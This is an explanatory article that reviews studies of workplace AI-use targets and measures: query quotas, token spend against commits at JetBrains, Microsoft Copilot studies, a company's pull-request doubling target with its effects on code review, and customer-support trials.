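People who liked the assistant padded their use too. Those who had tried it voluntarily in March made about 53 fewer queries a month when the quota fell, and 38 of the dropped queries were repeated or off-task.

The people who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month cut back the most, by about 59 queries a month. Roughly 20 of those were work-related and not repeated. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it sorts people by their own past use, and people with an unusually high month tend to use less afterwards whatever the quota is. Still, "no change" in useful queries overall may combine losses for some people with gains for others.

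### Did the lower quota raise sales?

Gong and colleagues estimate that monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7% when a branch lowered its quota. This is the study's most striking result, because it concerns an outcome, but also its least certain. The data cover just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, from a sales force of more than 2,000. A method designed for small numbers of branches gives a range of 1% to 14%. Leaving out any single branch barely changes the estimate, and it is 9% among people who stayed at the firm throughout.

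A 7% gain in sales is hard to explain by saved time alone. Salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month. If they work 160 hours a month and sell in proportion to the time they have, selling 7% more would take about 11 extra hours. Each dropped query would have to save about 22 minutes, but pasting in an old question takes seconds.

The study's correlations also imply a smaller effect. In months when a salesperson sent one more repeated or off-task query, sales were about 0.025% lower. Salespeople sent 28 fewer of these queries under the lower quota. At that rate, sales would be about 0.7% higher, a tenth of the estimated effect.

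The rest might come from better use of the assistant, or from having fewer queries to rush through at the end of the month, when salespeople may be trying to close orders. Something unrelated may also have changed in the same branches. Gong and colleagues say they can't separate the possible causes. A true effect of one or two per cent would fit within their range and be much easier to explain. Even an effect that small would show that the extra queries weren't helping.

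Each work-related query that wasn't a repeat was associated with about 0.018% higher sales. This doesn't show that the assistant increased sales, since a salesperson with more hospital visits to prepare for would both ask more questions and sell more. The evidence against treating all queries the same has also weakened. In the January case study, Gong and colleagues reported that people who sent more queries in total sold less, but in the September paper that relationship is too weak to distinguish from zero.

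### Is a lower quota better than none?

Having a quota probably got people at this firm to start using a useful tool they would otherwise have ignored, but setting it at that level probably also wasted their time. The study tests only the quota's level. No branch went from 200 to zero, so the case for a lower quota over none has to rest partly on other evidence.

The best support comes from a Chinese online education company that wanted its sales staff to use an algorithm to match prospective students with teachers for a trial class. Staff had been using it for only about 20% of prospective students, mostly the less promising ones. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes how Cao Xinyu and three colleagues divided 171 of the staff into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the algorithm, one couldn't, and one could choose. Their paper, *How Forced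 Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, reports that being forced to use the algorithm raised staff's use of it by 15.8 percentage points over the following month, when nobody had to use it.

The people whose success rate improved most while they had to use the algorithm also used it most afterwards, and they used it more for promising students. Habit could explain a general rise in use, but this pattern suggests they had learned what the algorithm could do. Cao warned that pressure without a clear explanation could increase resistance.

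That experiment had two advantages over a query quota for a chat assistant. Each forced use was part of a real sale, so people couldn't satisfy the rule with an unrelated question, such as one about air-fried fish. They could also see whether each use worked. Under a query quota, someone who rushes through 100 trivial questions on the last day of the month may learn only how to meet the quota.

People might still learn something from off-task queries. Someone who asks for a wedding speech learns how to describe what they want and how far to trust the result. If this practice still mattered by July, people who did less of it should have gradually become less likely to use the assistant for work. Gong and colleagues found no such decline in the months after branches switched. Practice may have mattered more in April, when most people were new to the assistant, but the study can't test that.

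The lower quota also seems to have still encouraged people to start using AI. First-time use rose briefly when branches adopted it, perhaps because 100 queries looked achievable to people who had given up on 200. A quarter of active users went past 110 queries, compared with only 5% who had gone past 220 under the old quota. The share of repeated or off-task queries fell to 18%. But 11% of active users now stopped at exactly 100, so some people were still using AI just to meet the quota.

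All this favours a modest quota over a high one, and probably a temporary quota over a permanent one. About nine-tenths of the increase in first use between March and June came in the first two months. After that, the quota brought in few new users, though everyone still had to meet it. A firm could drop the quota at that point and see who keeps using the assistant. If hardly anyone does, either the assistant wasn't much use or people had not learned to use it well, and requiring more queries would do little to fix either problem.

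A firm can also avoid individual quotas. The British law firm Shoosmiths (2025) offered its staff a shared bonus pot of £1 million if together they sent a million Copilot prompts in a year. Each prompt was worth £1 on average, divided among everyone eligible, so individuals had almost no financial reason to pad their usage and no fine to avoid. They reached the target four months early, according to Law Gazette, but that doesn't show the prompts were useful. City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot* reports that the firm's next £1 million is for becoming fluent in AI, with more attention to the quality of use.

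The medical-device firm's percentages shouldn't be applied directly to other companies. A target like Amazon's, which asked developers to use AI every week, takes far less padding to meet than a quota of 200 queries a month. Token rankings for coding agents could easily lead to more padding, since agents can use many tokens without an employee sending each query by hand, as a chat assistant requires. But heavy use of agents may well go with more output, because they do more of the job themselves, whereas an employee still has to act on a chat assistant's answer.

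## Do engineers who spend more on AI produce more?

Coding agents let researchers check whether heavy use goes with more output, because both token use and code are recorded. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied engineers at JetBrains, a programming-tools company with about 2,600 people. The company's internal gateway counts the tokens in every request to a coding agent. The researchers matched five weeks of these counts, from 29 June to 2 August 2026, to the commits of 404 engineers.

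JetBrains had set no target for AI use, so its engineers had little reason to inflate their usage. If token spend there is a poor guide to output, inflated usage is unlikely to be the cause.

### Comparing engineers and comparing weeks

One approach is to check whether the engineers who use the most tokens also commit the most. But engineers differ in skill, seniority and the kind of code they work on, and any of these could affect both their spending and their commits. The other approach is to check whether the same engineer commits more in weeks when they use more tokens than usual. This controls for differences between engineers that stay the same over the five weeks, but not for things that change from week to week, such as the difficulty of the task.

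At JetBrains the two approaches gave similar answers. A week with twice an engineer's usual tokens had about 10% more commits, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. Engineers who spent twice as much as their colleagues made about 8% more commits. The relationship between one engineer's weeks is roughly

commits ∝ tokens^0.13

so doubling the tokens multiplies commits by 2^0.13, or about 1.1, and ten times the tokens goes with about 35% more commits. If output rose in proportion to spending, the exponent would be 1.

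In the other direction, a week with twice the usual commits used about 20% more tokens. Both figures can be true because tokens and commits are only loosely related. Weeks with unusually many of either have only slightly more of the other than usual.

Commit counts are a rough measure of work, which could hide a stronger relationship. But even when Agarwal and colleagues used the number of lines changed to correct for this, a week with twice the commits had only about 40% more tokens. Delays between using AI and committing code don't explain the weak relationship either, because a day's tokens were most closely related to commits on the same day, and the relationship was gone after about four working days.

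Spending varied widely even between weeks with similar numbers of commits. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the engineers' weeks into fifths by number of commits. Within each fifth, the week at the 90th percentile of spend used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th. Four measures of work (commits, lines changed, commits linked to bugs, and days with a commit) together explained 38% of the variation in spend between engineers and 13% of the variation between one engineer's weeks. An engineer's role and team did not help predict their spend.

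Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in token spend in the sample, and the heaviest spenders were largely the same people throughout the five weeks. Token spend at JetBrains therefore looks mostly like a personal working habit. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) suggests that such habits could make a large difference to token use. It found that a coding task given to an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical question about code that a model answers in one go.

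Luck also contributes, because agents don't do a task the same way every time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs of the same prompt differed 30-fold, although reruns in its own tests varied by a factor of only 1.34. Over a week of many tasks, lucky and unlucky runs should largely cancel out, so luck probably explains little of a 39-fold gap.

The relationship is similarly weak across teams. In a 2025 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Measuring AI ROI Beyond Pull Request Counts*, the Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch reported a correlation of about 0.20 between a team's tokens per engineer and its productivity gain from AI, which means token use accounts for about 4% of the variation in gains.

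### Is the rest of the spending wasted?

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much of the spending was unrelated to that week's commits. They couldn't measure this directly because the gateway doesn't record what each request was for. Their lower bound was 4% of tokens, the share used in weeks with no commits. For an upper bound, they fitted curves to how an engineer's spending rose with commits, and used them to estimate what the engineer would have spent in a week with none. Under the two best-fitting curves, this baseline spending was about two fifths of all tokens.

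Much of that may be unavoidable. An agent has to read the surrounding code before it changes anything, and it may read as much for one change as for three. The two fifths also include tokens that engineers used in weeks when they wrote their commits by hand.

Most of the tokens engineers use are re-sent context. The median request at JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work and AI costs, reports that 96% of its customers' tokens are stored context and 0.4% are code written by models. So an engineer can use far more tokens by keeping one long session open instead of starting a new one. In weeks when JetBrains engineers spent more than their commits would predict, 31% of their requests came in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in other weeks. They also used a newly released model more in those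 weeks.

If engineers had used the extra tokens to write careless code, there should have been more bug fixes the following week, but there weren't. If they had used them to prepare for later work, more commits should have followed. After a day without commits, engineers did make about 15% more commits if they had spent heavily that day than if they had spent lightly, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

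### What did the engineers use agents for?

JetBrains also ran an anonymous survey of its staff, which drew 412 responses. People in technical roles gave 197 evaluations of the company's two main coding agents, 167 of which included an answer about the past week's use. In 89% of those 167, the respondent had used the agent for something other than coding, such as analysing data (52%), brainstorming (49%) or researching a topic (44%). In 63%, the respondent had used it for coding. An engineer who spent a week using an agent to investigate a redesign, then decided against it, would produce no commits but might save the company months of work.

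The survey doesn't show that such work accounts for the unexplained two fifths. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could match them to the token logs, and a brainstorming session may use very few tokens. Some of the spending clearly went to waste. Of the 67 substantive answers about what had wasted people's time, about half described wrong or low-quality output. In response to another question, 59% said that the week's tasks had created value in the form of experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value", which could describe either a sensible investment or experimenting for its own sake.

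In 91% of the evaluations, respondents said the agent had saved them time that week, and the median saving was 10 hours. The median was 3 hours for people who used the agent only for coding, and 10 for those who reported at least two other kinds of use. Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, so putting all of it into more of the same work would have raised output by a third.

These are people's own estimates, which can be unstable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in annual surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved a great deal over that period, so the true savings are unlikely to have fallen so sharply. Different people may have answered, or developers may have become used to AI and forgotten how long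 the work took without it.

The JetBrains question also covered only the respondent's own time. In the same survey, 55% of the 299 people who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to report this than other staff (73% against 50%). If an engineer saved two hours by having an agent write a design document, and four colleagues each spent an extra half hour working out what it meant, the survey would record two hours saved even though the team saved no time overall.

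### Why is the cost per commit misleading?

Some companies try to account for output by dividing tokens by commits or pull requests, which, unlike ranking people by tokens alone, penalises waste. But Agarwal and colleagues' results imply that the ratio falls whenever an engineer has a busy week. The table uses their finding that twice the commits go with 1.2 times the tokens, and an invented figure for the tokens in a usual week.

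| | Usual week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 8 | 16 |
| Tokens | 100 million | 120 million |
| Tokens per commit | 12.5 million | 7.5 million |

The ratio is 40% lower in the busy week (1.2 / 2 = 0.6), even if the engineer used the agent in the same way. It would fall further if the engineer split the same work into more commits. It also counts every commit as the agent's work, so someone who writes nearly everything by hand looks extremely efficient. A new model can raise the ratio, since JetBrains engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used only the newest model.

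Tokens per commit also doesn't reliably identify the worst offenders. Of the 34 engineers in the top tenth on this ratio in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were also in the top tenth in even-numbered weeks.

Ratios in dollars also usually leave out salaries. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) compared developers at its customers in the first quarter of 2026. The fifth who spent the least on tokens each used about $3 worth and merged 11 pull requests, while the fifth who spent the most each used $1,822 worth and merged 23. The reported cost per pull request rose more than 300-fold, from $0.28 to $89.32, and Jellyfish concluded that tokenmaxxing isn't cost effective at the extremes.

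But a developer's time costs much more than $3 a quarter. Jellyfish puts a junior developer's salary in the US at about $12,500 a month, or $37,500 a quarter. The last row below adds that salary to the cost of the tokens.

| Per developer, first quarter of 2026 | Lowest-spending fifth | Highest-spending fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 11 | 23 |
| Tokens | $3 | $1,822 |
| Tokens per pull request, as Jellyfish reports it | $0.28 | $89.32 |
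| Salary and tokens per pull request | $3,409 | $1,710 |

Each pull request costs half as much in the highest-spending group when salaries are included. This doesn't show that the tokens were worth buying, because those developers may have been more productive anyway. But at that salary, $1,822 of tokens pays for itself if it makes a developer about 5% more productive. An increase from $0.28 to $89.32 is therefore not a reason alone to cut spending.

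Jellyfish also summarises its data as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the throughput. But the tenfold figure is tokens per pull request (69 million for the top tenth of developers, against 7 million for the median), so someone who merges twice as many pull requests at that rate uses about twenty times as many tokens in total.

In a later report on 324 companies, Jellyfish found that output rose steeply over the first 0.7 million tokens, by nearly 11 pull requests per million, and then flattened. In a heading, Jellyfish says that the first million tokens "buys" about 11 pull requests. It is hard to believe that the tokens caused this rise. At that rate, 0.7 million tokens would produce nearly eight pull requests, but by Jellyfish's earlier figures the median developer uses ten times as many tokens for just one. People who barely use an AI coding tool probably include many who don't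 write much code, which could explain their low output.

At JetBrains, the top third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so capping their use would cut the bill the most. But their spending was more closely tied to output, with 36% of it unrelated to the week's commits, compared with just over half for everyone else. Shorter sessions and cheaper models for routine requests might save money without stopping anyone's work.

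### Microsoft's heavier weeks

Two studies at Microsoft found what look like much larger gains. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft software engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. They counted how often each engineer used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and compared the same engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter use. They also adjusted for hours spent in coding programs and web browsers, so that a week of heavy use wouldn't look productive just because the engineer had worked longer.

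| Interactions with Copilot in the week | Completed pull requests, compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | +21% |
| 42 to 164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

This result conflicts less with the JetBrains result than it seems to. Most of the gain comes from using Copilot at all, and going from moderate to heavy use adds almost no pull requests. The JetBrains estimate leaves out weeks with no tokens, so it compares only lighter and heavier use of an agent. Even at JetBrains' rate, an engineer who used 14 times as many tokens in their heaviest week as in their lightest would make about 40% more commits.

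The number of pull requests may understate what heavy use adds, because the pull requests also got bigger. Those that changed at least seven files were 47% more common in weeks of moderate use than in weeks of none, and 70% more common in weeks of heavy use. This makes it unlikely that engineers were just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

Heilman and colleagues also tested whether something other than Copilot could explain the higher output. If the cause were a deadline affecting the whole team, an engineer's Copilot use should also predict their teammates' output, but teammates' output differed by only 1% to 2%. If the cause were engineers having more energy in some weeks, their use of AI in Word, Excel and similar programs should predict pull requests too, and it hardly did. The previous week's Copilot use added almost nothing to the prediction, which is evidence against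 productive spells lasting several weeks.

Easier work could still explain the link between Copilot use and pull requests. A clearly defined feature in familiar code may both make Copilot unusually helpful and let an engineer finish pull requests quickly. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that only a randomised experiment could settle it. Their adjustment for hours could also make the estimate too low, because comparing weeks with equal coding time hides any time Copilot saves.

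*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the use of two newer tools, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, at Microsoft in early 2026. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. This comparison doesn't adjust for hours worked, and someone who takes three days off has fewer days on which to use an agent or merge anything. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association.

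Their separate estimate of the effect of adopting the tools is better evidence. They used the output of engineers who had never used either tool to predict what early adopters would have merged without them, and found that the adopters merged 24% more than predicted. When they pretended that adoption had happened three months earlier, the method correctly found almost no effect. However, early adopters chose to adopt, and both studies were written by employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

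### What can observational data settle?

Comparing an engineer's weeks can't show whether heavy AI use raises output or busy weeks raise AI use. Suppose AI made no difference to output, and an engineer who used an agent on every task had five tasks one week and ten the next. Tokens and commits would both double, and the extra tokens would appear to have produced the extra commits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that asked its engineers to double their output, has the same difficulty and notes that heavy use may result from high productivity as much as cause it.

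The bias can also go the other way. An engineer stuck on an obscure bug may run an agent all week and commit one line. Without the agent, the fix might have taken two weeks, so weeks like this make tokens look less useful than they are. JetBrains' 10% could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of the effect of doubling an engineer's budget.

A manager who ranks engineers by tokens is using spend to predict output, which requires a close relationship between the two but not a causal one. At JetBrains the relationship was too loose for the ranking to be much use, even though no target encouraged engineers to pad their usage. The result might be different at a company with newer code or less varied work, and some JetBrains engineers may have used tokens to test the company's own AI products. But a company that wants to judge people by tokens would need evidence that the relationship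 is much closer among its own staff.

Even if engineers who spent more on AI always produced more commits or pull requests, that wouldn't show that their work was better. *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), by Faros AI, another vendor of engineering analytics, gives figures for 22,000 developers. Greater AI use went with 34% more completed tasks but also 54% more bugs per developer. Denisov-Blanch described a team of 350 people whose pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI. A model trained to imitate expert reviewers estimated that the team's useful output had barely changed, while the effort it spent redoing recent work had risen about two and a half times.

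It is easier to tell whether AI increases output when something other than workload changes how much AI engineers use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jellyfish's data on 718 firms, which adopted AI tools at different times partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. After firms adopted coding agents, commits rose by 20% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of issues engineers resolved didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. Code reviews took longer, which may have offset some of the gain. This is better evidence that agents increase the amount of code than any comparison of busy and quiet weeks, but it measures the effect of adopting agents rather than of spending more on them.

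On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using it. Most switched to an older model, and the timing was unrelated to their workload. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The measure had little room to improve, because more than 90% of their pull requests were already being merged, nearly always by the person who wrote them.

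Hua's study tests the choice of model, not the amount of spending. A company could test spending in a similar way by capping or raising different teams' budgets on different dates. The medical-device firm did this by accident with its quota.

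## What happened when a company set an output target instead?

A company can also set a target for what its engineers produce and leave them to decide how much AI to use. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company did this in an email to its engineers. The goal was to use AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month.

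*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, studies the company from January 2024 to April 2026 using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It was unusually well suited to such a target because it did not limit token use, encouraged experiments and had a lot of new code. The researchers therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

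### How much did output rise?

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers' months with no output, rose by a factor of 2.31. The company met its target about two months early.

Little of this increase came at the time of the announcement. When the study controlled for who was using AI, output was only about 10% higher after June 2025 than before, and that difference disappeared when it also controlled for how much AI each person had used. Output rose when individual developers took up AI, and some had done so well before the email. The target probably prompted many of the others to start, but everyone received it at the same time, so the study can't separate its effect from other company-wide changes that summer.

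To estimate what AI contributed, Hao He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and removed any change that affected the whole company in a given month. They found a jump of about 12% when a developer began using AI, and a further gain that grew with the number of lines AI had written for that person. At the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, the further gain was about 31%, so the total was

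1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.46

The second part grows slowly, and in this model doubling the number of lines AI has written for a developer is associated with less than 2% more output. This part is also less certain than the first, because productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster, which could make practice look more valuable than it is.

The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for all developers at once. The cause might have been better models, AI review bots, tools missing from the usage logs, or something unrelated to AI. The main estimate excludes this shared rise from AI's effect, whereas the first row of the table would include all of it.

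| Comparison | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Average developer, early 2025 and April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Same developer with and without AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 |
| Same developer before and after adopting AI, averaged over all later months | 1.22 |
| Adopters and people who had not yet adopted AI (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 |

The third figure is lower than the second because it includes the early months, when people had used AI very little. The methods in the last row also exclude earlier adopters from the comparison group, which is a sensible precaution when the effect of adoption changes over time. But by early 2026 few developers had still not adopted AI, and their output was rising too. If adopters' output doubled while everyone else's rose 1.4-fold, for example, these methods would estimate AI's effect as 2 / 1.4, or about 1.43. Neither estimate in that row is clearly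 distinguishable from zero.

Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had produced at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI. Counting them as non-users would make the measured gain too small. So AI very probably raised output at this company, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison used.

The gain was also uneven. In a simpler version of the analysis, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in code repositories started since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers at all levels gained by similar amounts, while managers, who had been writing little code, gained 86%.

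Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Total AI use probably rose less steeply, because these figures exclude Cursor, which many developers used at first and the company later dropped. If the relationship found at JetBrains held here, twenty times the tokens would be associated with about 48% more commits. Even the lowest estimate in the table, valued at an engineer's salary, would cover the $856 if the extra pull requests were worth as much as the old ones.

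### Did developers pad the count?

An engineer who splits one change into five pull requests produces five times the count with no extra work. Hao He and colleagues looked for signs of this in the timing of the increase, the size of the changes, the type of work and the hours people worked.

Developers can split pull requests without AI, so they could have started the day they read the email. Those who never adopted AI had the same target, yet the increase came when people started using the tools. This makes widespread padding by hand unlikely. It doesn't rule out padding that began with AI, which is a serious possibility because an agent makes extra pull requests easy to produce.

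Pull requests also grew, whereas splitting should make them smaller. The median went from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Splitting alone can't explain this, but splitting combined with wordy AI-written code could. The check is also weaker under the strictest controls for calendar time. With those controls, pull requests rose by about 15% when a developer adopted AI, but total lines changed rose by only about 6%, which could easily be chance.

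The researchers sorted pull requests by type, using their titles and branch names. At April 2026 levels of use, AI was associated with 2.1 times as many new features per developer, 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Routine maintenance grew about as much as pull requests overall, so developers hadn't met the target mainly by updating dependencies and tidying documentation. However, a third of pull requests fitted no category, and AI tools may title the same work differently from how people would. The increase in bug fixes could mean that engineers were clearing old faults or creating new ones.

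Longer hours explain only a little of the increase. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and activity outside their normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Extra days account for at most about a fifth of the growth associated with AI. The timestamps can't show whether people worked harder on the days they were active, or gave up things that leave no record in the code, such as helping a new colleague.

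None of the four checks measures the value of the added code. An engineer could pass them all by using an agent during office hours to build a large, clearly titled feature that no customer wanted. The data didn't include the company's issue tracker or release records, so the researchers couldn't count the problems solved or the features that reached customers.

### Who reviewed the extra code?

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company turned to automated reviewers, and the share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

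Those percentages understate the change in one way and overstate it in another, because the total number of pull requests was growing so fast. For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it later had about 310. The table applies the percentages to those totals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
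| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so careful review continued, but it fell far behind the volume of code. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

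A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it, and such silent approvals were common before AI. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an analysis of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests went through review without a comment. At this company, the share of human reviews that were silent rose from about 56% to 69%, which is high but not extraordinary. Still, some approvals elsewhere are a formality. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and others said large AI-written changes strained their attention.

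Pull requests labelled as AI-created drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. They were no less likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review seems to have affected all code, not just the code AI wrote.

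Waiting times across the company lengthened during 2025. They then recovered, but mostly because more pull requests skipped careful review. Among those that still got written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge. Review was also a bottleneck at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where a larger share of code changes needed revision after the firms adopted agents, and reviews involved more comments.

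### Did quality suffer?

The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. Hao He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon afterwards. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other code, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. This suggests busy authors more than faulty code, although the check misses any faults that colleagues repaired.

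All this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence against slower damage, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were looking. The study has no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to change in a few years.

The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays steady. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other companies' systems, set its staff a similar doubling goal in August 2025. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that its pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. Incidents per change barely moved, but engineers had 2.9 times as many incidents to deal with, up from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. None was a spectacular AI-caused failure, which the company credits to safeguards that limit the harm from any one fault.

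### Theatre, or a real gain with a hidden cost?

The AI use at the company in the study was mostly not automation theatre. It changed how developers worked and very probably increased their output, and the target gave nobody credit for tokens or queries. Some of the code review, however, may have become theatre. An approval from someone who hasn't read the code only looks like a check, much like the ceremonial inspections that Meyer and Rowan described. The data can't show how many silent approvals were given without reading the code.

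So the company probably did produce more code, but with drawbacks that the target didn't measure. Reviewers already have more work, and the rest of the harm depends on how good the AI reviewers are. If they catch as many faults as a hurried colleague would, the company may have lost little by using them, especially on small, low-risk changes. But a colleague who reviews code also learns how it works, and nobody on the team gains that knowledge from an automated review.

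### Is an output target better than a usage target?

A merged pull request is harder to fake than the repeated queries that helped staff at the medical-device firm meet their quota. A person or an automated system has to approve it, and at the company in the study every merged change went into the live product automatically, so a careless change could break the product.

That protection weakens as AI takes over both writing and approving code. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) is an engineer's account of merging 170 pull requests in seven days, 153 of them through a cloud system that runs coding agents. The total is nearly four times what the average developer in the study opened in a month. All 170 may have been useful, but effort no longer protects the count from padding when one person can raise it this far in a week.

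Weighting each change by its size can make splitting pointless. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI, so five small pull requests count for about as much as the one large change they came from. However, a feature nobody wants can still score highly if it would take many hours to reproduce.

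Companies that target the number of merged pull requests usually know that the measure is crude. In Fin's *2×*, the technology chief of the software company Intercom argues that leaders shouldn't wait for a perfect measure, because pressure on this one exposes bottlenecks they can fix. The post also reports a 54% smaller backlog of product defects and 35% less downtime from faulty code changes. A pull request count doesn't measure such results, but the post is an argument for the target by an executive who championed it, not an independent test. Intercom also set a usage target. It wanted Claude Code to drive more than 80% of pull requests within six weeks, then raised the goal to 95%.

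Unlike a usage quota, an output target can discourage people from learning the tool. Suppose a developer loses a fifth of one month's output while learning it, then produces 12% more than before. The developer recovers the lost work in under two months, but someone with a deadline this month has a good reason to put off learning, and may have the same reason next month.

For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large software company in pairs from the same team, one of whom used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Many said managers expected faster work now that developers had AI. Tighter deadlines left them no time to explore it, so they fell back on methods they already knew and never gained the skill that would have saved time. One developer called this "a chicken or egg problem", and the paper names it the "productivity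 pressure paradox".

The interviews show how pressure can backfire but not how often it does. Both members of each pair had the same manager, so pressure alone can't explain why the typical frequent user had used Copilot on 33 days in two months and the typical infrequent user on five or six. Miller and colleagues found that frequent users were more inclined to experiment and to keep trying after a failure. They recommend setting aside time for learning and giving demonstrations on a team's own tasks, which several developers had found more useful than general training.

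The doubling target evidently didn't stop developers at the company in the study from learning. Since their gain grew with use, a firm that demanded the same result without giving people time to practise might well see a smaller one. The study can't test this, because all its developers worked under the same generous conditions.

A target for merged pull requests gives reviewers no credit. A developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* complained that reviewing is "not factored into anything". An engineer who spends a day finding a serious flaw in a colleague's change lowers the count in two ways, by writing nothing that day and by delaying the merge. Honeycomb tried to guard against such neglect by pairing its doubling goal with two limits: fewer than 3% of changes should cause a failure, and the work of responding to incidents should stay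 sustainable. When it published these limits, it was close to meeting the first and said the second already needed correcting.

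## What do trials of AI tools at work find?

Trials and staged rollouts can separate an AI tool's effect from other changes at a company better than a study of a company-wide usage target can. Most also let people ignore the tool, so they have little reason to inflate their use.

### Customer support

One of the clearest gains comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer support agents who worked for a large business software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet.

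The AI assistant raised the number of problems customer service agents solved per hour by 15%. Problems solved per hour is a good measure because an agent who used AI to hurry customers away would solve fewer problems. Agents finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once, and solved the customer's problem slightly more often. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often.

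The less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, solving 30% more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. They still followed the suggestions more over time, so a usage target would have pushed them to do more of what was making their work slightly worse. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed AI suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%, so ranking those agents by AI use would put the best ones near the bottom.

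The AI assistant sometimes failed, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether agents had learned from it. During these outages, agents still did better than they had before they got the assistant, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. This supports the argument that people can learn from using a tool, though those who followed the suggestions closely may have been keener learners anyway.

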